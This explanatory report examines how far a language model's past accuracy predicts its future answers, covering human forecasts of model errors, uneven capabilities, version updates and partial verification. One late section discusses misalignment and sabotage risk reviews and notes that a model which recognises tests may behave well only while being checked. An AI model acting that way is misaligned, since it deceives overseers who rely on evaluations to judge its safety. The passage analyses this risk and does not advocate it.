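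BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones (46% of the time, compared with 32%). If a model gets a basic question about colour wrong, people are likely to revise their estimate of whether it can answer a hard chemistry question, but a right answer makes little difference. This would be reasonable if the model were a person, since almost any chemist knows basic facts about colour.

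The survey also included expectations that proved wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly answered what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed a question about which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stuck a knife in a man's heart or one who took games away from a son for skipping school. These examples don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

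People seem to be better at judging other people. In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, respondents knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. When they were more confident that a human would get the next question right, that human was right more often. The relation between confidence and accuracy was less clear for language models.

### How a better model can give worse results

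Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question.

A user tries both models. She correctly concludes that the first can do only arithmetic, so she asks it nothing else and gets only right answers. She sees the second do multivariable calculus and assumes it can do all of mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

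She also gets more right answers from the second model. Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. The first model gives her 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives her 200 right and 100 wrong. The better model therefore leaves her worse off if a wrong answer does her more harm than a right one does her good.

Any model that gets at least one question wrong can score lower than a weaker model that gets at least one right, if people choose which questions to ask each model. If they ask the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker one only a question it gets right, the stronger model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. This can't happen if both models answer the same questions, because a model that is at least as good on every question is at least as good on any mix of them. The proof shows only that a reversal is possible, since real users would rarely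 choose questions so badly.

To see how people's actual expectations fit different models, Vafa and colleagues scored each belief as

yb + c(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and c is again the relative cost of a mistake. They divided the total by the highest total possible for that model, so perfect foresight would score 1. A user who weighs costs this way should consult the model only if her confidence is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

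| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, wrong answers carry almost all the weight, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was too low for every model, and slightly lower for GPT-4 than for the others. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

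The evidence for a difference between models is rather weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, the researchers estimated it from 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think. Dividing by each model's highest possible total also removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes, so people who put the same questions to both models would still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The scores do support the more modest claim that people were bad at foreseeing mistakes, and no better at it with a more capable model.

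### Consultants with and without GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a creative task about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

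The other task was a business case in which consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5% answered correctly. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, about 19 percentage points fewer on average. Many consultants must therefore have followed GPT-4 to a wrong answer when they would have found the right one alone.

The researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. Although *Organization Science* formally published the study in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026), GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve the case. The study is still relevant because the consultants were professionals working on familiar kinds of problem, and they didn't notice where GPT-4's help stopped being good.

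Chiang and Yin (2021) found that users relied on a model more in unfamiliar cases. This is understandable, because people are less sure of their own judgement in those cases, but the model's record on familiar cases gives them less reason to rely on it there.

### Is what people find hard also hard for models?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that were easy for people were also easier for language models. But no level of difficulty was low enough for users to count on even the larger and more heavily trained models to make no mistakes. In a later collection of examples, they describe similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, and stronger models have since replaced those models too.

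Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked at the relation question by question. They took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that the formula

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

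fits the results as well as possible. A question has a high β if even able models tend to get it wrong.

They then compared β with measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the rank correlations were weak, zero or negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The number of steps correlated with β at 0.49 in GSM8K, another mathematics set, but at −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for the models (−0.28). In ARC, a set of school questions, even expert ratings of "easy", "medium" and "hard" were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

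These results conflict less with the 2024 findings than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues compared questions within a single dataset, where difficulty may not vary much, and several of their measures only approximate how many people would get a question wrong. A model can still be much more reliable on simple sums than on research problems. But the partner is comparing one tax question with other tax questions, so the weak correlations are more relevant to her. An accountant's opinion that her question is no harder than the checked ones would be only weak evidence that the adviser will get it right.

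Difficulty for some models was a better guide to difficulty for others. When Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate β, accuracy fell steadily as β rose. The accountants might therefore learn more from which questions other advisers got wrong than from their own sense of what is hard, though someone would first have to mark those advisers' answers.

### Ropes, mazes and coloured grids

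Some of the widest recent gaps between people and models come from visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 images covering 17 kinds of task. One task is to follow a tangled rope and list the labelled points along it. Another is to find which two openings of a hedge maze are connected. The designers chose shapes and routes that a short verbal description can't capture, so one has to keep looking back at the image. Three people took about half a minute per image.

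| System | Solved by looking | Solved with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Three people, on average | 96.1% | not tested |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the six models tested without tools, but it scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Raising its reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased the cost nearly a hundredfold but raised the number of solved images only from two to nine out of 85. It also solved two when it received only the questions, without the images.

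In the second column, the models worked as coding agents that could write and run programs to analyse the image. This helped a lot with matching shapes but much less with following paths. The agents also missed errors in their own programs' output. In one maze, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as an open path, and the agent accepted the resulting route even though the mistake was plainly visible in the picture it had just drawn.

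With only 85 images, the difference between GPT-5.5's nine correct answers and Fable 5's three could be chance. The scores don't measure how well these models see in general, because the images are AI-generated and the designers built the tasks around something people do well. But the gap between people and models is far too large to be chance, and few people who knew only Fable 5's results in coding and reasoning would have expected it to have such trouble following a rope.

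A change of format can be enough to produce such a gap. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 480 puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when each grid was a table of numbers that stood for colours. When the same grids were pictures, it solved 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could also run code. People, who saw pictures, solved 73.0%.

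Neither score reliably measured whether o3 or the two other models had understood the puzzles. When given pictures, the models often described the right rule but then failed to produce the right grid. When given numbers, they sometimes relied on accidental patterns. For one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a rule that sorted shapes partly by their colour codes, which the designers had assigned arbitrarily.

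Gaps like these can also close quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested their models before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so their results may understate what the strongest models can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on a benchmark in which an agent has to explore its surroundings and work out its own goals. Astra scored 62.7% when the software running it let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning, so what looks like a missing skill can be partly a limitation of the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

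Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from a review that people still have advantages, such as on long tasks and truly new problems, but that these have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. They cite a comparison in which earlier AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. An employer comparing two people would not normally expect the one who did better over two hours to do worse over a week. The review also suggests that a list of a model's known weaknesses may not stay accurate for long.

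### Measuring similarity from the model's side

If people's sense of similarity is a poor guide, one could instead measure what each task demands and what each model can do. Prunty and colleagues compare this to predicting an athlete's next high jump. It helps to know that she can clear two metres, but knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts helps only if one also knows how high the bars were.

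*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes increasing levels of demand on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. A language model uses these descriptions to rate each test question. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

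The researchers tested how well such ratings predict success, using 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, they fitted a statistical predictor to its past results, the demands of the questions, and a rating of how hard each answer was to guess. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | AUC | Calibration error |
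|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the fitting | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of the fitting | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting from a model's average accuracy would give an AUC of only 0.5, because every question would get the same chance of success. The demand ratings therefore add information, even for benchmarks that are new to the predictor. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found, because a school grade combines many demands in one number, whereas the predictor keeps them separate and learns from a model's own results which ones matter.

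The predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. The researchers attribute this to their data, which include too few very hard questions and lack some combinations of demands. They expect wider coverage to restore the lost accuracy but have not tested this. A small average calibration error can also hide larger errors on particular kinds of question, for the same reason Hu gives about risk scores and groups of people.

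Prunty and colleagues used a related method in August 2026 to profile six systems from Google and OpenAI. The systems differed in overall ability, but their profiles were similar. All six systems were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaker in reasoning about objects and their uses. Jagged capability may therefore follow a fairly regular pattern at this broad level. The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered in their work, and combined the answers with the profiles to score how well each system suited each activity.

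These scores have not yet been shown to predict success at work. The profiling method was tested on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered those abilities well, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the method. The paper describes the scores as a way to compare systems and choose candidates for a trial, and states that they are not probabilities of success. It also acknowledges that a model may do a task differently from a person, so the abilities that employees consider important may not be the ones the model needs.

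A profile of the tax adviser could show the partner that her question is more demanding than those the accountants checked. It would be less useful for finding a gap in what the adviser knows about partnerships. The 2025 method has only five knowledge scales, each covering a broad field, so her question and an employee's question about wages would probably fall on the same scale. A scale that broad is unlikely to show whether her adviser knows the New York rule that most systems missed in the Vals AI test.

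## Does a record carry over from one model version to the next?

Suppose the vendor of the tax adviser releases a new version before the partner asks her question. The 2,000 answers the accountants checked came from the old version, so the 95% describes a system that she won't be using.

### What an update can change

Developers may change a model's training data, size or training method, or only the tools and instructions around it. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to GPT-6 Astra alone and to ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around the same model. Astra alone solved seven, and ProofCouncil solved nine at about fifty times the cost.

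Providers often give other companies' software access to a model under a fixed name, and they can later switch that name to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who used one such name to test ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

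Two copies of a system with the same name can also come to behave differently. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a diagnostic system that two hospitals update separately, each with its own patients' data. The copies may then give different diagnoses for patients who are alike in every relevant way.

Keeping the old version isn't always safer, because the tax law may have changed since its release.

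### Lost and gained answers

Suppose the accountants put the same 2,000 questions to the new version. It correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions that the old version got wrong, but misses 60 of the 1,900 that the old version got right. Its score rises from 95% to 96.5%, but 60 of its 70 errors are new. Researchers call these new errors negative flips.

The effect of the lost answers depends on which topics they cover. Few employees will notice if they are spread evenly over all topics. But if all 60 are among 200 questions about stock options that the old version always got right, accuracy on that topic has fallen from 100% to 70% even though the overall score went up.

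*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. So at most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right.

The best-known result from the study is that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it, and it answered "no" to nearly every number. Half the numbers were prime, so always answering "no" would have scored 50%. When Chen and colleagues didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%, so much of the drop came from a change in how the model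 followed instructions rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

In the programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The new version was better at programming, but a company that fed its output straight into other software would have seen most of it fail.

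### How many right answers survive an update

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted lost answers for five updates to small open models. They used six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Some of the results were:

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
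| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +19.6 | 2,510 | 152 (6.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

The first two rows describe the same update and a similar rise in accuracy, but the share of lost answers differs by a factor of eleven. In one of the lost answers, the old version correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey.

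Some of these losses are probably due to luck. The older Qwen model got only 41.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and it had to choose an option without working through the problem. Some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new version can't be expected to repeat. On GSM8K, where the old version was right about nine times in ten, the new version also got nearly all of those questions right. The tax adviser's record is more like the GSM8K one, which is mildly reassuring. But these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading ones, and they ran without extended reasoning.

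The figures also provide good evidence that records carry over. In half of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, the new version kept at least about 80% of the old right answers, and it kept fewer than half in only one. The Llama update left the MMLU-Pro score almost unchanged, and the new version was right on 71% of the questions the old version had got right but only about 13% of those the old version had got wrong, so the old result for a question was a useful guide to the new one. This is partly because some questions are easier for any model, so it doesn't prove that the two versions had much else in common. But the reason may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the new version's answers.

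Predicting which answers will be lost is harder. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence separated lost answers from surviving ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old version was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In three trials that judged risk by differences between the two versions, accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third.

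The accountants are in a better position because they have already marked 2,000 old answers. They can run the same questions again and reread only the answers whose conclusions have changed, which in the example above would be 150 to 160. The adviser's employees would get an up-to-date record with little rereading, but the partner would learn nothing new about partnerships.

### When people have got used to the old version

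People who use a system regularly learn when to rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested this with a 150-round game in which a classifier advised human players. Halfway through, they replaced an 80% accurate classifier with an 85% accurate one. Teams did better if the new classifier's errors fitted what the players had learned, but worse if it made new kinds of error, despite its higher accuracy. The results of the teams that did worse then stabilised as the players learned the new pattern.

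Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates:

C = (questions that both versions get right) / (questions that the old version got right).

The adviser's update scores 1,840/1,900, or 96.8%. Developers can train a new version to score higher on this measure, but they may have to give up some accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes such a trade-off in image classifiers that learn new classes. Protecting the old classes reduces lost answers but can leave the model worse at the new ones.

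Hatherley focuses on what doctors can understand about an update. He uses "update opacity" to mean that experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Suppose a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The second diagnosis may not be correct, even though it comes from the newer version.

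Newness can be a weak reason to trust one version over another. The adviser's two versions disagree on 150 questions where one of them is right, and the new version is right on 90 of these, or 60%. An employee who notices that the advice has changed should therefore have much less confidence in the new answer than the new version's 96.5% score suggests.

Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. Hatherley argues that this is less of a problem because people can ask an expert why, and because one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used system. The first point is weaker for chatbots, which also give a reason when asked, though that reason may not describe what changed inside the model. Hatherley has a similar worry about software that generates explanations for a model's outputs. He also considers "update cards" that list what is new in each version,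 but thinks they would be too general to settle a particular case, and too much work if the system changes every other day.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly addresses this question for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

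Under this arrangement, the FDA approves a way of testing and each new version has to pass, so no one has to assume that the old version's accuracy carries over. But if the adviser were a medical device and its plan required only that average accuracy not fall, the update with 60 new errors would pass. The manufacturer would need to add a limit on lost answers, or minimum scores for particular groups of patients. Even then, update opacity would remain, because a doctor could know that a version had passed its tests without knowing why it had changed its diagnosis.

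### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

An old record can help predict a new version's accuracy, even when individual answers change, if performance changes smoothly from one version to the next. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which small models did little better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

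Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a tax return has L fields, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole return is right is then p^L. For a return with 30 fields:

| Accuracy on each field | Chance that all 30 are right |
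|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

A model that improves steadily from 90% to 99% accuracy on single fields of a tax return will seem to go from hopeless to fairly good at whole returns. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic. When they counted the wrong characters in each answer, instead of checking only whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

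The jump is still real for a taxpayer, who needs the whole return to be right, but someone who had tracked accuracy on single fields could have seen it coming. Choosing the right measure beforehand is hard, since a smooth one is much easier to find once the ability has appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

Some forecasts of a new model's performance have been accurate. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The models shared a training method, so a trend fitted to the small ones extended to the large one. But loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so an accurate forecast of it does not show how well the model will do on partnership tax.

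Averages can hide uneven progress between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scores it two points higher on coding. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Astra leads Sol overall by 166 to 162. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits Astra's score into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Whether the update counts as a general improvement depends partly on which tasks an index includes.

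Progress can also be so fast that an old record soon understates what models can do. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a revised version of the test, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of such a large rise. Anyone who concluded from the first score that AI couldn't do such mathematics would have been wrong within 14 months.

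The new record also has limits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four models solved none.

### Why the record was good

Whether a good record still counts after an update also depends on what made it good. Suppose the old adviser never filed a fraudulent tax return. Its record would look the same whether it had no way to file returns or an accountant approved every return before filing. In the first case, the record is no evidence about a new version that can file returns. In the second, the record is more useful if an accountant still approves every return.

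This distinction matters for the safety of the most capable models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

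If the models have been safe so far partly because their capabilities are limited, their record is weaker evidence about their successors than it might seem, since each new version is likely to be more capable. The successors may still be safe, but their safety would have to come from something else, such as better training or closer monitoring.

Developers use evidence from earlier models to make claims about later ones. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two of its models to be very low and argued that the same would hold for future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope is sensible because it commits the developer to reassess when a model falls outside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that severe, undetected misalignment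 is unlikely in the current ones, but acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

An earlier model's record is some evidence about its successor, because successive models from one company share much of their training. A serious problem in one would be a reason to look for it in the next. The record is weaker evidence if the newer model is better at recognising tests, because that model may then behave well only while people are checking.

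Some of the limits on capability already appear to be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

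## What if only some of the answers could be checked?

A record can mislead even if neither the system nor the questions have changed. Suppose the tax adviser has given employees 10,000 answers, 4,000 to routine questions and 6,000 to unusual ones. The accountants had time to check 2,000 of them. They preferred answers they could look up quickly, so they checked 1,600 routine answers and only 400 unusual ones. As before, 99% of the checked routine answers were right (1,584) and 79% of the unusual ones (316), which makes 95% overall. How many of all 10,000 were right depends on what one assumes about the 8,000 that nobody checked:

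| Assumption | Share of all 10,000 answers that were right |
|---|---|
| The checked answers are like a random sample of all answers | 95% |
| Within each kind, unchecked answers are as good as checked ones | 87% |
| The same for routine answers, but only 60% of the unchecked unusual ones are right | 76.4% |
| The same for routine answers, but nothing is known about the unchecked unusual ones | 42.8% to 98.8% |

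The second figure comes from reweighting. The accountants checked 40% of the routine answers, so each checked answer stands for 2.5 answers. They checked one in 15 of the unusual answers, so each of those stands for 15. That gives 1,584 × 2.5 + 316 × 15 = 8,700 right answers.

The third figure would apply if the accountants had skipped the unusual questions that were hardest to look up, and the adviser had also done worse on those. The fourth allows for the 5,600 unchecked unusual answers being all wrong or all right. Also dropping the assumption about routine answers widens the range to 19% to 99%.

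The usual confidence interval, from about 94% to 96%, accounts for chance in a random sample but not for the accountants' preferences. If they checked another 2,000 answers in the same way, the interval would get narrower but would still be centered on the wrong number.

### Heart scans and verification bias

The problem is an old one in medicine. To find out how accurate a new test is, researchers compare its results with those of a definitive test. The definitive test is often expensive or invasive, so doctors order it mainly for patients whose first result was positive. The statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the first correction in 1983. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have the definitive test,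 an invasive examination of the arteries:

| Scan result | Patients | Had the definitive test | Diseased | Not diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 | 232 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 | 39 |

Among the 471, the scan detected the disease in 195 of the 200 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 97.5%. It correctly cleared only 39 of the 271 who didn't, a specificity of 14.4%. On these figures, the scan rarely misses the disease but gives a false alarm for most people without it.

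Begg and Greenes' method assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had the definitive test are as likely to be diseased as those who didn't. Five of the 44 tested patients with negative scans were diseased, so about 144 of all 1,265 patients with negative scans should be. Likewise, about 650 of the 1,423 patients with positive scans should be diseased. The scan then detects 650 of 794 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 81.9%. Its specificity rises to 59.2% and its overall accuracy from 49.7% to 65.9%. Selective checking had therefore made the scan look less accurate than it was, although it had the opposite effect for the adviser.

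The method leaves some figures unchanged, such as the 45.7% of tested patients with a positive scan who were diseased. *BMJ Open*'s *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such predictive values are unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. Likewise, an employee with an unusual question can use the 79% figure even though the firm can't use the 95%, provided that the accountants' choice of which unusual answers to check was unrelated to whether those answers were right.

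Doctors do use other information, such as symptoms. Arifin and Yusof also fit a model in which the decision to verify can depend on the disease itself. That model gives a sensitivity of 71.2%, a specificity of 64.4%, and a 65.5% share of positive patients who are diseased. Which model is right depends on how the doctors chose whom to verify, which the table doesn't show. Even if the first model is right, its estimate of sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 68% to 93%, because it estimates the number of missed cases from only five patients.

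An intermediate approach is to state how strongly the choice could have depended on the truth. For medical tests, a method by Zhou takes a range for how much likelier doctors are to verify a diseased patient than a healthy one with the same result, and returns lower and upper limits on accuracy. The same can be done for the adviser. Suppose the accountants were k times as likely to check an unusual answer if it was right as if it was wrong. They found 316 right and 84 wrong, so

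right unusual answers = 6,000 × 316 / (316 + 84k).

If k is 1, the result is 79%, as before. If k could be anything from ½ to 2, the adviser's accuracy on all 10,000 questions is between 78.8% and 92.6%. The 60% assumption in the first table corresponds to a k of about 2.4. These limits are much more useful than 42.8% to 98.8%, and the accountants may be able to judge whether they were twice as likely to pick right answers. If they marked a random sample of the unchecked answers, they wouldn't have to guess.

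### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Machine learning researchers call this difficulty the selective labels problem. It arises when a person's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court can find out whether he reoffends, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. A program trained on past outcomes therefore learns how likely people are to reoffend given that a judge released them, and its test score measures its accuracy only on such people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that evaluators face this problem whenever their data come from the decision process they hope to improve.

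Reweighting often fails here because it works only when every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no such defendant was ever released, there are no outcomes to reweight, just as the adviser's record contains no partnership questions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with the experts' decisions. If experts almost always decide a type of case the same way, the method treats that decision as correct and uses it as the label. The researchers tried this on the first report about each of 47,305 children from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The method made little difference because staff rarely rejected reports predictably enough for it to add many labels. The researchers then altered the data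 so that staff confidently and correctly rejected many more reports. A model trained only on the investigated cases now did badly on the rejected ones, and nobody could have detected this from its results on investigated cases. The method works only if the experts are right when they agree, and confirming that would require the missing outcomes.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, avoid that assumption by using disagreement between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known, so researchers can have the program detain the ten it rates most dangerous, then compare how many of the remaining 80 reoffended with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. This method, called contraction, works even if judges notice things that aren't in the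 data. But cases must be assigned to judges at random, and the method can't evaluate a program that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

The accountants could use the idea if they received questions at random and one of them checked far more unusual answers than the others. Her extra results would show how well the adviser does on answers that her colleagues usually skip.

### How large the error can be

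Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, measured the effect in simulations where they knew every outcome. They generated 10,000 cases with two features and a yes-or-no outcome that depended partly on chance. Their model gave the exact probability of each outcome, and its true accuracy was 75%. They then hid some of the outcomes in five different ways.

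Hiding half of the outcomes at random left the measured accuracy at its true value of 75%. It fell to 63% when hard cases were more likely to have visible outcomes, and rose to 85% when easy cases were. In the other two simulations, the chance of seeing an outcome depended on whether it was yes or no. Measured accuracy stayed at 75%, but only because the model happened to be equally accurate on yes and no outcomes. The true share of its "yes" predictions that were right was also 75%, but it appeared to be 61% in one simulation and 86% in the other.

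Weighting each visible case by one over its chance of being visible recovered the true figures in all five simulations. But Corbin and colleagues had set those chances themselves, whereas in practice evaluators have to estimate them.

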